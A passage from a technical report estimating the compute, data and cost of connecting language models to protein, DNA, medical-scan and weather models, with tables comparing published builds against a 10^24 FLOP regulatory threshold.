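| BioReason-Pro | ESM3 | Qwen3 | Language side | 133,492 proteins from UniProt | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Protein runs by Fesser and colleagues | ESM3, 1.4 billion, frozen | Qwen3, 1.7 or 4 billion | Projection layer, LoRA | Up to 20,000 examples from the BioReason-Pro data | One H100 for up to 3 days, then one H200 for up to 7 |
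| STELLA | ESM3, 1.4 billion, frozen | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Projection layer, whole language model | About 248,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot | Eight A100s for 51 hours |
| Prot2Text-V2 | ESM-2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Projection layer, LoRA in both models | About 250,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot | Eight A100s, 12 + 24 passes |
| PepLLM | ESM-2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Projection layer, LoRA | About 32,000 protein–peptide pairs | One machine with several GPUs, 10 passes |
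| BIOVERSE | Several, 8 to 458 million for proteins, frozen | Granite, 8 billion | Projection layer, then LoRA | UniProt proteins with Gene Ontology terms | 30,000 to 500,000 steps per stage |
| Prompteina | Complexa | Two Qwen3 text encoders, 8 billion each, frozen | Text layers and the whole protein generator | 52.4 million captions for 1.8 million protein chains | 12,900 H100-hours |

### Why the costs differ

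A language model with eight billion parameters takes almost five times as much computation per token as one with 1.7 billion, but the larger model does not always give much better results. Xiao and colleagues tried three related language models in STELLA and scored the descriptions by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the database text on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.485, the one with eight billion 0.523 and the one with 14 billion 0.522. A developer who could accept slightly worse descriptions could use the smallest model, which needs about four fifths less computation than the one with eight billion parameters.

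The length of the biological input can affect the cost as much. Prot2Text-V2 and PepLLM give the language model one list of numbers for every residue, so a protein of 400 residues takes up 400 positions. BIOVERSE pools the protein into one list, which takes up a single position. If the question and answer together take 100 tokens, the first approach processes about five times as many positions as the second. DNA inputs can be much longer. A single gene often has thousands of letters, and BioReason processes two versions of the sequence.

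Repeated passes over the data also add to training time. Fei and colleagues made 24 fine-tuning passes over nearly the same set of proteins that Xiao and colleagues went through six times. Reinforcement learning can take longer than all the fine-tuning, because the system has to generate several complete answers to every question.

A developer can avoid training the language model. In *QProtFuse*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained only a small network on top of a frozen ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Given a protein and a question, the system searches 284,526 existing records for proteins likely to have the same answer. The ten best records then go to an unmodified language model, which writes the reply.

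With Qwen3-8B as the writer, this raised the average score from 4.3 to 6.2 out of 10, as judged by another language model. Prot2Text-V2, trained on the same records, scored 6.6. When Pan and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger language model, their system scored 6.7. Their system still did worse on word overlap, where Prot2Text-V2 has an advantage because it was trained to write in the database's style. The first record their system chose had a matching description only 16% of the time. But a developer using this approach can switch to a better language model without further training.

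These differences in method might change the computing cost a hundredfold, but even the most expensive option costs little compared with training a large scientific model. Access to paired data has a stronger effect on what a developer can build, and a developer who lacks it cannot simply rent it like computing power.

### Who paid for the paired data

UniProt, the Gene Ontology and KEGG are archives used repeatedly in these projects. UniProt collects protein sequences, and the curators of its Swiss-Prot section read research papers and summarise what each protein does. The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found, so that curators at different institutions can label them consistently. KEGG maps how genes and molecules interact in pathways, including those that go wrong in disease. Swiss-Prot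 dates from 1986, KEGG from 1995 and the Gene Ontology from 1998.

A retrofit's budget includes none of that work. If each of STELLA's 248,000 descriptions took a curator one hour, writing them would take one person about 140 years at 1,800 working hours a year, whereas the training took a little over two days. An entry adapted from a closely related protein takes less than an hour, and one that draws on several papers takes far longer. The estimate also leaves out the laboratory experiments behind the papers.

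Even this archive is small by the standards of language model training. Developers of chatbots that accept images usually train the projection layer on one dataset and use another to teach the system to follow instructions. Xiao and colleagues used the same proteins for both stages because good protein-text pairs are scarce.

STELLA's performance also depends on how well the archive covers a protein. Its descriptions had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.43 for test proteins with at most one structural relative in the training data, and 0.67 for those with 20 or more. Xiao and colleagues also tested STELLA on recently described proteins from a later release of Swiss-Prot, which are closer to the ones a researcher would want to ask about. The score fell from 0.53 to 0.19. They attribute the fall to unfamiliar structures and functions. Newer entries may also use different wording, which would lower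 a score based on word overlap even when the biology is right.

Developers have found some ways around the shortage of written descriptions. For PepLLM, Qian and colleagues used established programs to calculate binding properties from known three-dimensional structures, so they did not need written descriptions. For single cells, Tsou and colleagues reused text from the CellWhisperer project, where a language model had expanded short labels for cell type and tissue into sentences. The labels came from CellxGene, a public collection of more than 1,800 datasets. Both methods still need an archive. The first needs structures that laboratories have solved, and the second needs cells that biologists have identified.

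The price of a protein interface is therefore a poor estimate of the price in a field without such archives. A developer can produce millions of captions for the cost of computing if software can calculate the relevant facts from the data. But when only an expert can say what a measurement means, as would be the case for a company with a new type of sensor and no record of what its readings mean, the developer has to pay experts for labels, which may cost far more than the training.

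This difference offers an output-based exemption little protection for protein models, where it matters most. Proteins have some of the best public archives in science, and protein models such as ESM3 are among the largest that the exemption covers. The case is less clear for DNA models, because the BioReason data supports one type of question about a limited set of diseases, far less than a general conversation about any genome that Evo 2 can read.

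### Designing proteins from text

Prompteina was the most expensive model in the table to build. It accepts language as input but does not produce any. Lee and colleagues first trained the new text layers for 2,600 steps while keeping most of Complexa, the original generator, frozen. They then trained the entire generator on written captions for 816,000 steps, followed by 10,200 steps to link phrases to particular residues and 465,000 steps to design proteins that bind a given target.

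The final models took about 12,900 H100-hours, equivalent to 67 days on a machine with eight H100s. This would cost $35,000 to $46,000 at October's prices. Their compute, estimated by the hardware method, is about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times as much as STELLA's and about 2% of the compute used to train the largest ESM3.

There were too few curated descriptions for that much training, so Lee and colleagues generated their text. They took 1.8 million protein chains from experimental structures, predicted structures and synthetic pairs, and gathered up to 59 kinds of fact about each chain from databases, research papers and the atomic coordinates. A large Qwen3 model then wrote 52.4 million captions from different selections of these facts, which took about 3,700 hours on H200 GPUs. In a check of 80 captions, about 10% of the factual claims had no basis in the source facts, often because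 the model had replaced a description such as "high" with an invented number.

The size of this dataset seems to have mattered. The developers of Chroma, an earlier protein generator, had about 45,000 captions from public databases. Lee and colleagues note that this shortage restricted Chroma's design and that its developers found text control unreliable. Prompteina generated the requested fold class 96% of the time when the prompt specified one of three broad classes. It was much less reliable on details, such as the number of bonds between particular residues.

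Longer training mainly improved the finer details. In a test run of about 47,000 steps, the model produced the right broad class 92% of the time, compared with 94% after the full 816,000 steps. Its accuracy on 35 finer categories of fold rose from 27% to 56%. A developer who needed only rough control through text could probably have stopped training much earlier.

Prompteina used about 30 times as many GPU-hours as STELLA, on faster GPUs, yet a test based on output type would detect STELLA's language interface and not Prompteina's. The amount of compute used to add a language interface therefore does not predict whether such a test will detect it.

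### What the published figures leave out

Authors usually report the computing for the final version of a system. STELLA's 51 hours cover one combination of encoder and language model, but Xiao and colleagues also compared 11 combinations in shorter runs and tested three more language models in full-length runs. If every pass took as long as it did in the main run, these runs would total about 540 hours on eight GPUs, or ten times the reported figure. The true total could be lower because some of the language models were smaller, or higher because this estimate excludes failed runs and several other experiments. At H100 prices, 540 hours would cost $12,000 to $15,000.

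Lee and colleagues state, more explicitly than is usual, that their 12,900 hours exclude the comparison runs, dataset construction and evaluation. Caption writing alone adds more than a quarter to the GPU time.

The reported costs also exclude staff time, and STELLA and Prompteina each have ten authors. Later developers can avoid part of this cost because Xiao, Fei, Lee and their colleagues all released their code.

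Published builds also give a favourable picture of the chances of success, since a group whose interface never worked has little reason to publish. The encoders whose size the papers specify have three billion parameters or fewer. ProteinChat, which Xiao and colleagues list among earlier systems, connects an encoder from the xTrimo family to a language model with 13 billion parameters, but that family includes models far smaller than its 100-billion-parameter flagship. These builds therefore provide no measured cost for adding an interface to the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models.

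## Reported costs for imaging and weather models

The protein interfaces described above copy a method that researchers developed on ordinary photographs in early 2023. Radiologists' reports have since made the method easy to apply to medical scans. It is harder to apply to weather models, mainly because so little text describes their output.

### Photographs

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model of up to 11 billion parameters by training a network of 188 million parameters between them on 129 million captioned images. Training the largest version took up to nine days on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs, or 3,456 GPU-hours. That was little computing even for the time. Flamingo, an earlier 80-billion-parameter system, had 54 times as many trained parameters but correctly answered 56% of a standard set of questions about photographs,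 compared with 65% for BLIP-2.

Three months later, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, trained only a linear projection layer. This took ten hours on four A100s, but the system sometimes repeated itself or wrote in fragments. Zhu and colleagues then had it draft 5,000 longer image descriptions, corrected them with ChatGPT and by hand, and kept about 3,500. Training on these for seven more minutes on one GPU made the answers more natural. The total of about 40 GPU-hours excludes the large amount of compute used earlier to train BLIP-2's connecting network, which the new layer was built on.

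LLaVA, the system introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did not use that network and needed 112 GPU-hours, about a thirtieth of BLIP-2's total. Its developers trained a projection layer on captioned images, then trained the layer and the language model together on questions and answers. They produced the questions and answers by giving a text-only language model the captions and object positions for each image and instructing it to write conversations as if it could see the image.

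*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) adapted LLaVA to medicine in 15 hours. The model was trained on figures and captions from biomedical papers, then on conversations that GPT-4 wrote from the captions and surrounding text. GPT-4 also graded the model's answers to 193 questions about new images, where a score of 100 meant they were as good as GPT-4's own answers, which it wrote using the captions. LLaVA scored 36 before any medical training, 23 after the caption stage and 50 after both stages. Training the projection layer on captions alone made the system worse at answering questions, presumably because it learned to write captions instead.

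| Build | Encoder, frozen throughout | Language model | Weights trained | Image-text pairs | GPUs and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | ViT-g | FlanT5, 11 billion, frozen | Connecting network | 129 million | 16 A100s, under 9 days |
| MiniGPT-4 | ViT-g with BLIP-2's network | Vicuna, frozen | Projection layer | 5 million, then 3,500 | Four A100s, 10 hours, then one A100, 7 minutes |
| LLaVA | CLIP | Vicuna | Projection layer, then language model as well | 595,000, then 158,000 | Eight A100s, under 14 hours |
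| LLaVA-Med | From LLaVA | 7 billion | As for LLaVA | 600,000, then 60,000 | Eight A100s, 15 hours |
| LLaVA-1.5, independent rerun | CLIP | Vicuna, 7 billion | As for LLaVA | 558,000, then 665,000 | Eight A6000s, 25 hours |

The last row comes from *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues, 2024), which describes retraining LLaVA's successor many times to study a fault in it. Each run took 200 GPU-hours on A6000s, workstation GPUs with about half the peak speed of an A100. That is equivalent to about 100 GPU-hours on A100s, close to the original developers' figure. The paper gives a total of "roughly 800 GPU hours" for 32 versions, but this apparently counts hours on an eight-GPU machine, since 32 runs of 25 hours make 800. The total would then be 6,400 GPU-hours.

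Training fewer weights does not necessarily save time. *SVIT* (2023) reports that the second training stage of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 took 21 hours on eight A100s, whether the language model was trained with LoRA or in full. This fits the earlier calculation that freezing weights saves more memory than computation.

These costs could be too low for scientific models, because the encoders had already learned from text. CLIP's developers trained it on images with their captions, so its representations reflect distinctions that people put into words. Most protein and weather models have not learned from text. Hinck and colleagues also tried DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without language, but their accuracy measurements were too noisy to show whether it did better or worse. Medical scans provide clearer evidence.

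### Three-dimensional scans

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that form a three-dimensional image. Radiologists write reports on these scans as part of normal care, so hospitals accumulate paired images and text. Two public collections, CT-RATE for the chest and Merlin for the abdomen, each have about 25,000 scans with reports.

*Resolution Meets Reduction* (Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such an interface costs. The team, at the German Cancer Research Center, connected four frozen encoders to language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and trained projection layers and LoRA adapters. Their longest run took about 240 H100-hours, or about 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP by the hardware method, and would cost $660 to $850 at October's prices.

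Their best system had a macro F1 score of 49.5% on CT-RATE, compared with 48.0% for the best earlier system. Macro F1 averages the scores for 18 abnormalities and penalises both missed and false findings. On average, the system mentioned 47% of the abnormalities in the radiologists' reports, and 53% of its findings matched theirs, so a radiologist would still have to check every scan.

A language model can use an encoder that was trained without text. Three of the four encoders had learned from scans alone, and two of those, Primus and Curia, gave the best results, scoring 48.9% and 48.5% on CT-RATE in validation tests with the simplest projection layer. The one encoder trained with reports, also called Merlin, scored 32.0%. The gap does not mean that text harms an encoder, because this encoder had learned from far fewer scans (25,000, compared with 2.2 million for Primus) and has a different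 design.

Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation*, found the same with another encoder trained only on unlabelled CT scans. They joined it to a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and scored 42.9% on CT-RATE, just above the earlier record they cite. The main difficulty was that the language model tended to write reports without using the scan. Most of the text in a report describes normal anatomy, so a model can do well in training by writing that everything looks normal. They got around this by training on abnormal findings alone before training on full reports. They argue that the method would also work for models of genomes or sensor readings, although their results are for CT only.

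Some kinds of scan have far fewer reports. PET/CT combines a CT scan with an image of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and doctors use it to follow cancers. For *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation*, Jiao, Shang and colleagues (2025) collected 824 scans with reports from four Chinese hospitals over 12 years, and used 663 to train their models. This took 5.6 to 8.6 hours on two A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, and would cost only $30 to $60 even at H100 prices. They also had two senior physicians write and cross-check reports for 135 scans from a public German collection. The physicians' work almost certainly cost many times more than the computing.

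Other recent projects also keep the scan encoder frozen. *DiffVP* (2026) connects a frozen encoder to Llama 2. *nnFoundation* (2026) replaces the image encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model that already accepts pictures, with one for three-dimensional scans. In November 2026, *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* compared two interfaces to a frozen CT encoder, each trained on only two Nvidia B200 GPUs.

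| Build | Encoder, frozen | Language model, with LoRA | Scans with reports | Reported training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | RadFM, one copy each for PET and CT | Qwen3, 8 billion | 663 | Two A800s, 5.6 to 8.6 hours | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) 31% above earlier methods |
| Suprijadi and colleagues | Primus, 150 million, or Curia, 86 million | Several, 1.7 to 4 billion | 22,590 from CT-RATE or 19,361 from Merlin | Up to 240 H100-hours | F1 of 49.5% on CT-RATE and 49.0% on Merlin |
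| Bumgardner and colleagues | LeJEPA ViT-Large | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | From CT-RATE | Four phases | F1 of 42.9% on CT-RATE |
| *DiffVP* | 3D ResNet-18 | Llama 2, 7 billion | From RadGenome-ChestCT | Four H20s, 10 passes | F1 of 42.1% on RadGenome-ChestCT |

### Did the cost fall?

The medical interface in the table that took the fewest GPU-hours used about a seventh as many as LLaVA-Med, partly because it had so little training data. Developers who want the best scores now use more computation. The longest run by Suprijadi and colleagues took about six times as much computation as LLaVA-Med, even though its language model was less than a third of the size.

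The main reason is the length of the input. A flat image takes about 250 positions in the language model's input, while each scan in that run took 13,824. Suprijadi and colleagues also tried compressing each scan to 1,728 positions, which removes most of the language model's computation. With this compression, the best score with Primus fell from 48.9% to 47.3% on CT-RATE and from 49.2% to 46.0% on Merlin.

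A larger language model did not reliably improve the score. Apart from one failed run, switching between five language models changed the score by two to five points, while the gap between the better and worse encoders was more than ten. Qwen3-VL-2B, which had already been trained to interpret images, beat a text-only model of the same size in all four comparisons, even without its original image encoder. For a developer who downloads such a model, part of the work of connecting it is already done.

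Finding a good recipe cost far more than any single run. The whole project used about 60,000 A100-hours and 6,000 H100-hours. This is about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4% of the compute used to train the largest ESM3, and would cost $180,000 to $230,000 if every GPU were priced as an H100. As with the protein runs, most of the compute went to comparisons that later developers can skip.

### Why weather is harder

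A weather model can output millions of numbers for a single moment. The model in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) uses a coarse global grid of 120 by 240 points with 69 variables at each, or about two million numbers. On the quarter-degree grid that leading models use, the same variables would come to about 72 million. A CT scan of 192 slices with 512 by 512 points each has 50 million, so size alone is not the obstacle. But a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps has 40 of these quarter-degree outputs, or almost three billion numbers.

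A language model can accept this much data only in compressed form. If each eight-by-eight block of grid points became one input position, a single moment would take 16,200 positions, more than the longest CT input above. Each position would have to summarise an area about 220 kilometres across at the equator. That may be enough to describe a storm system, but heavy compression can easily lose the wind speed at one place and hour, which is what a sailor wants. The CT results support this, since higher resolution helped most with small features such as gallstones and kidney cysts.

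Text describing the atmosphere is also scarce. Many photographs on the web have captions and most scans have reports, but weather services have little reason to describe the whole atmosphere in words every six hours. Their forecasters write about one region for a particular audience, and they also draw on radar, satellite pictures and experience, so some of what they write has no counterpart in the model's output. Satellite photographs are easier to handle because they are flat images like the ones LLaVA accepts.

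### Systems that write about the weather

The Shipping Forecast is a bulletin the UK's Met Office issues for 31 sea areas, using a small vocabulary and a strict format. In *The promising potential of vision language models*, Steele, Orus and colleagues (2025) trained a system to write it. They turned the Met Office's forecast fields into one-second videos, with a frame for each hour of the day, and paired each video with the text that meteorologists had issued for the same sea area. Three months of forecasts gave about 1,500 pairs, and they trained the system on 70% of them.

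They fine-tuned Nova Lite, an Amazon model that accepts video, training separate versions for wind, visibility and other parts of the bulletin. A typical run took 60 to 90 minutes on 32 H100s, or 32 to 48 GPU-hours, which costs $90 to $170 at October's prices.

The trained system scored 52% on a strict measure of word overlap with the official text. A language model with no extra training scored 62% when given a written summary of the fields and 21 examples. Steele and colleagues expect video to work better eventually, because a written summary discards information. The trained system had particular trouble reading numbers from a colour scale. Its score for weather type rose from 21% to 41% when the team replaced continuous colours with labelled categories.

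*SynopticBench* (2026) fine-tuned general image-and-text models, including LLaVA-1.5, to write forecast discussions from weather maps. Forecasters write these discussions to explain the reasoning behind a local forecast. The paper matched each text to the nearest run of GFS, the US government's global forecasting model, and discarded texts with no run within 12 hours. It also removed texts that appeared to look more than 48 hours ahead. *SynopticBench* trained the whole projection layer, as LLaVA did, but used LoRA to train less than 2% of the language model.

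Both projects trained a general model to interpret weather images. Neither used the representations inside an AI forecasting model, so they are not retrofits in the sense used here. The difference may not matter much for an output-based exemption, because a developer could draw any exempt weather model's forecasts as maps and pass them to such a system.

Other projects combine language and weather without producing text. *Personalized Adapter for Large Meteorology Model on Devices* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LM-Weather, which adds adapters to language models such as GPT-2 so that they can predict weather station readings. This is the reverse of a retrofit, since it starts with a language model instead of a scientific one, and its output is a series of numbers. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) uses a frozen language model to convert forecasters'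 written discussions into numbers, which a small projection of about 320,000 weights feeds into a model that predicts the strength of tropical cyclones. Like Prompteina, this system takes language as input but does not produce it.

### What a global forecasting model would need

None of these systems connects a language model to the inside of a leading global forecasting model such as Aurora or GraphCast, but the connection looks feasible. According to *Xaurora* (2026), Aurora has an encoder that converts the state of the atmosphere into a grid of representations, a large network that processes the grid, and a decoder that converts the result back into weather variables. A projection layer could read the grid after the large network has processed it, when it contains the forecast.

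Even the encoder's output contains a good deal of usable information. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes an experiment that skips the middle network in GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather and decodes the encoder's output directly. For many variables, the large-scale patterns in the resulting maps already look much like those in the full forecast. The CT results suggest that a language model could learn to read the same grid, though this experiment does not prove it.

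The training would take little compute. If a developer uses 16,200 positions for each field and 500 tokens for the question and answer, three passes over 100,000 examples come to about five billion tokens. With a frozen eight-billion-parameter language model, 4PD gives 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The formula leaves out comparing each position with the others, which might add half as much again with inputs this long. The total would still be about 0.02% of the compute for the Commission's 10^24 FLOP weather model.

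The 100,000 examples would be harder to obtain, because the system would need text written by forecasters to learn which parts of a forecast matter and how to explain them. Software could use weather archives to generate an almost unlimited number of questions with numerical answers, such as what the wind speed was at a given place and hour. But those examples would mostly teach the system to look up values, which a language model can already do by calling a forecasting model as a tool, as in Zephyrus.

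Some of that text exists, but nobody has matched it to the data. At the rate Steele and colleagues achieved, ten years of Shipping Forecasts would give about 60,000 pairs, provided the Met Office has kept the corresponding forecast fields. A national weather service could assemble these pairs more easily than an outside developer. The bulletins are in a public archive, but the Met Office provides the forecast fields only on request, under a licence for non-commercial research.

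### The fields on one scale

The hardware method, which gives upper limits, makes it possible to compare these builds with the protein interfaces.

| Data | Build | Training pairs | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | BLIP-2 | 129 million | 3,456 (A100) | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Photographs | LLaVA | 753,000 | 112 (A100) | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Medical figures | LLaVA-Med | 660,000 | 120 (A100) | 6.7 × 10^19 |
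| Proteins | STELLA | 248,000 | 408 (A100) | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Proteins | Fine-tuning by Fesser and colleagues | Up to 20,000 | 72 (H100) | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| CT scans | Longest run by Suprijadi and colleagues | About 20,000 | 240 (H100) | 4.3 × 10^20 |
| Weather | One run by Steele and colleagues | About 1,050 | 48 (H100) | 8.5 × 10^19 |
| PET/CT scans | Jiao and colleagues | 663 | 17 (A800) | 9.7 × 10^18 |

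Excluding BLIP-2, computation varies across the builds by a factor of about 40, and the number of pairs by more than 1,000. The pairs are not equivalent, because a radiology report contains much more information than a web caption. Every build in the table, including BLIP-2, used less than 0.2% of the Commission's figure of 10^24 FLOP.

A developer can build an interface with a small dataset, but the dataset limits what the interface can discuss. The PET/CT system writes reports on lymphoma patients, and the Shipping Forecast system writes parts of one bulletin in a fixed vocabulary. The shortage of text may therefore delay a general conversational interface to a weather model longer than the cost of computing would. Developers of CT models face much less delay, because hospitals produce more scans and reports every day.

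## Experiments on how much training and data the connection needs

Published interfaces differ in encoder, language model, data and training all at once, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. Experiments that change one thing at a time show that a developer can get relevant words out of a language model by training very little, but good answers on unfamiliar cases take much more work.

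### Training a single layer

The early experiments used photographs. In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built Frozen, a system in which they trained an image encoder until an unchanged language model could describe the images. The training changed the encoder, which in a retrofit is the part the developer already has.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, using a method they called LiMBeR. They froze both models and trained only a linear projection layer between them on about three million captioned images. The layer had at most 12.6 million weights.

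In a similar system trained for comparison, the encoder and a set of adapters in the language model could also change. The frozen version scored 54.9 on a caption measure that rewards informative words, and the comparison system scored 47.5. The comparison system was slightly better at answering questions about images (41.5% correct, against 40.3%). Training more of the system therefore helped very little. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) also kept both models frozen, and added a linear layer in the other direction to convert text into the image model's format.

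Merullo and colleagues then compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP learned from images with full captions, and NF-ResNet-50 from images with category labels such as "hippo". BEIT learned only by filling in hidden parts of images, which is much closer to how most scientific models learn.

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Named the animal correctly | Questions correct |
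|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image at all | – | – | – | 37.0% |

With BEIT, the language model wrote fluent captions that were roughly right. When it named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one, and its mistakes were about as close to the truth as those it made with CLIP. But it answered questions less accurately with BEIT than with no image.

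The projection layer explained only part of BEIT's low caption score. Merullo and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the encoders' representations, and these typically found less fine detail in BEIT's than in the other two. Fine-tuning BEIT on images labelled by category raised its caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, close to CLIP's.

Some scientific models have already been trained on labels of this kind. ESM3 was trained partly on function keywords, so it probably resembles the labelled encoders more than it resembles BEIT. ESM-2, Evo 2 and global weather models were not trained on such labels. The BEIT result may still overstate how hard a modern retrofit is, because developers now usually adapt the language model too. Two of the CT encoders described earlier were also trained without text, and they produced the best reports once the language model had adapters.

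### More passes through the same data

The largest controlled study of scientific interfaces is the one by Fesser and colleagues, whose protein runs provided the cost estimates above. They trained each system on one of three tasks, then tested it on new examples of a familiar kind and on examples of a kind missing from the training data:

- For DNA, the system names the disease that a mutation leads to. The encoder is the 1.1-billion-parameter Evo 2, and the unseen cases come from other molecular pathways.
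- For gene activity, the system picks the best drug target from five genes. The encoder is TranscriptFormer, a model of single cells, and the unseen cases are from hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer.
- For proteins, the system lists a protein's functions. The encoder is the smallest ESM3, and the unseen cases come from two other species.

Training updated the projection layer and the language model's LoRA adapters but left the encoders frozen. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter language model after different numbers of passes through the same examples. Protein scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missing and wrong functions.

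| Passes | DNA, familiar | DNA, unseen | Gene activity, familiar | Gene activity, unseen | Proteins, familiar | Proteins, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 58% | 22% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 72% | 68% | 61% | 37% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 87% | 74% | 88% | 55% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 91% | 70% | 88% | 56% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 88% | 69% | 86% | 54% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The DNA scores start high because each question names the genes and the pathway, so the language model can often guess the disease. (Other researchers later altered the DNA given to these same systems, as the next section describes.)

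On the DNA task, accuracy on familiar pathways kept rising until the sixteenth pass through the training data, while accuracy on unseen pathways peaked at the fourth and then fell. The system was increasingly learning the particular examples it was trained on. The fall is only five points, and fewer than 450 of the 1,449 DNA examples are left for testing after about 1,000 go to training. One such result could be chance, but much the same thing happened in the other two tasks and with a four-billion-parameter language model. With Google's Gemma 4 E2B, accuracy on the unseen disease levelled off instead of falling.

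The effect can be much larger for other unseen cases. When Fesser and colleagues held back three cell types instead of a disease, accuracy on the unseen cells fell from 61% after one training pass to 39% after four.

### More examples

For proteins, Fesser and colleagues also trained on different numbers of examples, using each example once. The smaller language model's score on unseen species rose from 0.12 with 4,000 examples to 0.22 with 12,000, and was the same with 20,000. The larger model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.29 with the first 8,000 examples, and only to 0.31 with all 20,000. Adding examples did not cause the decline that repeated passes did.

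Each of these protein scores comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little. For example, the smaller model scored 0.18 on familiar species after one pass over 4,000 examples in this experiment, but 0.28 after one pass in the repeated-pass experiment, which used the same amount of data according to the appendix.

Because of this flattening, collecting more of the same data may not fix an unreliable interface. A developer may instead need examples from more species, diseases or pathways, which are harder to obtain because biologists must have studied them first.

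### Recovering accuracy on unseen cases

Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy. In a system already fine-tuned for eight passes over the DNA data, 16 passes of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen pathways from 73% to 82%. For gene activity, accuracy on the unseen disease rose from 55% to 69%, although accuracy on familiar diseases fell from 88% to 79%.

The protein results look far better than these. The larger model's score on unseen species rose from 0.34 to 0.96 after four passes of reinforcement learning, but the system is unlikely to have learned so much biology so quickly. Fesser and colleagues used the same measure to reward and test it, and they note that this language model tends to keep reasoning without giving a final answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish in a form that the scoring program can read.

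In the gene activity task, the program could read a final answer in 79% of outputs before reinforcement learning and in all of them after one pass. Accuracy then rose from 50% to 67% over the next three passes, so the system improved at the task itself, not only at giving readable answers.

Ordinary text helped even more on DNA. When the language model was first trained on the biology documents mentioned earlier, its accuracy on unseen pathways after the same fine-tuning was 94%, compared with 72% without that training. Fesser and colleagues did not remove documents that overlap with the test questions, so the model may simply have learned about those pathways from the documents. Either way, the improvement required no extra paired data and did not come from the DNA encoder.

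### What each improvement costs

The DNA settings allow a rough estimate of the computation each step takes. An example has at most 1,024 tokens of text and two sequences of 2,048 letters, for a total of 5,120 positions. With 1,000 examples, one fine-tuning pass takes at most 4.4 × 10^16 FLOP by the earlier formula, which an H100 at half its peak speed would finish in about 90 seconds. A pass of reinforcement learning takes roughly ten times as much computation, because the system writes eight answers to every question and then processes each answer again.

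| Training for the DNA task | Approximate total FLOP | Familiar pathways | Unseen pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | 58% |
| 1 pass | 4 × 10^16 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 passes | 2 × 10^17 | 87% | 74% |
| 16 passes | 7 × 10^17 | 91% | 70% |
| 8 passes, then 16 of reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^18 | 92% | 82% |
| Biology documents, then 8 passes | 2 × 10^18 | 84% | 94% |

The first pass adds ten points on unseen pathways, and reinforcement learning brings the total gain to 24 points for about 170 times as much compute. Another comparison in the study puts fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning at 89% instead of 82%, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Oddly, the system in the last row did better on unseen pathways than on familiar ones.

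Every row uses far less compute than training an exempt model, and even the row with the most compute comes to less than 0.001% of the 10^24 FLOP used for the largest ESM3. Compute is therefore unlikely to stop a developer who wants better answers, though finding the right mix of training might. With eight training passes in total, the smaller model did best on unseen pathways (78%) when three were fine-tuning and five were reinforcement learning. It reached 71% with fine-tuning alone and 62% with reinforcement learning alone.

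Larger models might change these results. Increasing the language model from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised the best fine-tuned score on unseen cases by two points for DNA, six for gene activity and 0.09 for proteins. Fesser and colleagues did not test a language model near the size of today's best ones, and models that large may need less training to handle a new pathway. They also tested only one encoder size for each kind of data, so the results do not show whether a language model could read the largest ESM3 more or less easily than the smallest.

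Each task also used only one type of question, with an answer that a program could check. A biologist might ask about a protein's function, then its stability, then how to purify it, and 90% accuracy on one type of question is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

### Connecting models with a few hundred pairs

This training still needs paired data, which is scarce for weather models and for new kinds of instrument. Several groups have therefore tried to connect separately trained models using very few pairs. They usually test whether the system can pick the right description of an image or a molecule from a list, which is easier than writing a description.

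The number of paired examples used has fallen quickly. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) used tens of thousands, while earlier research had used tens of millions. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) used 500 or fewer.

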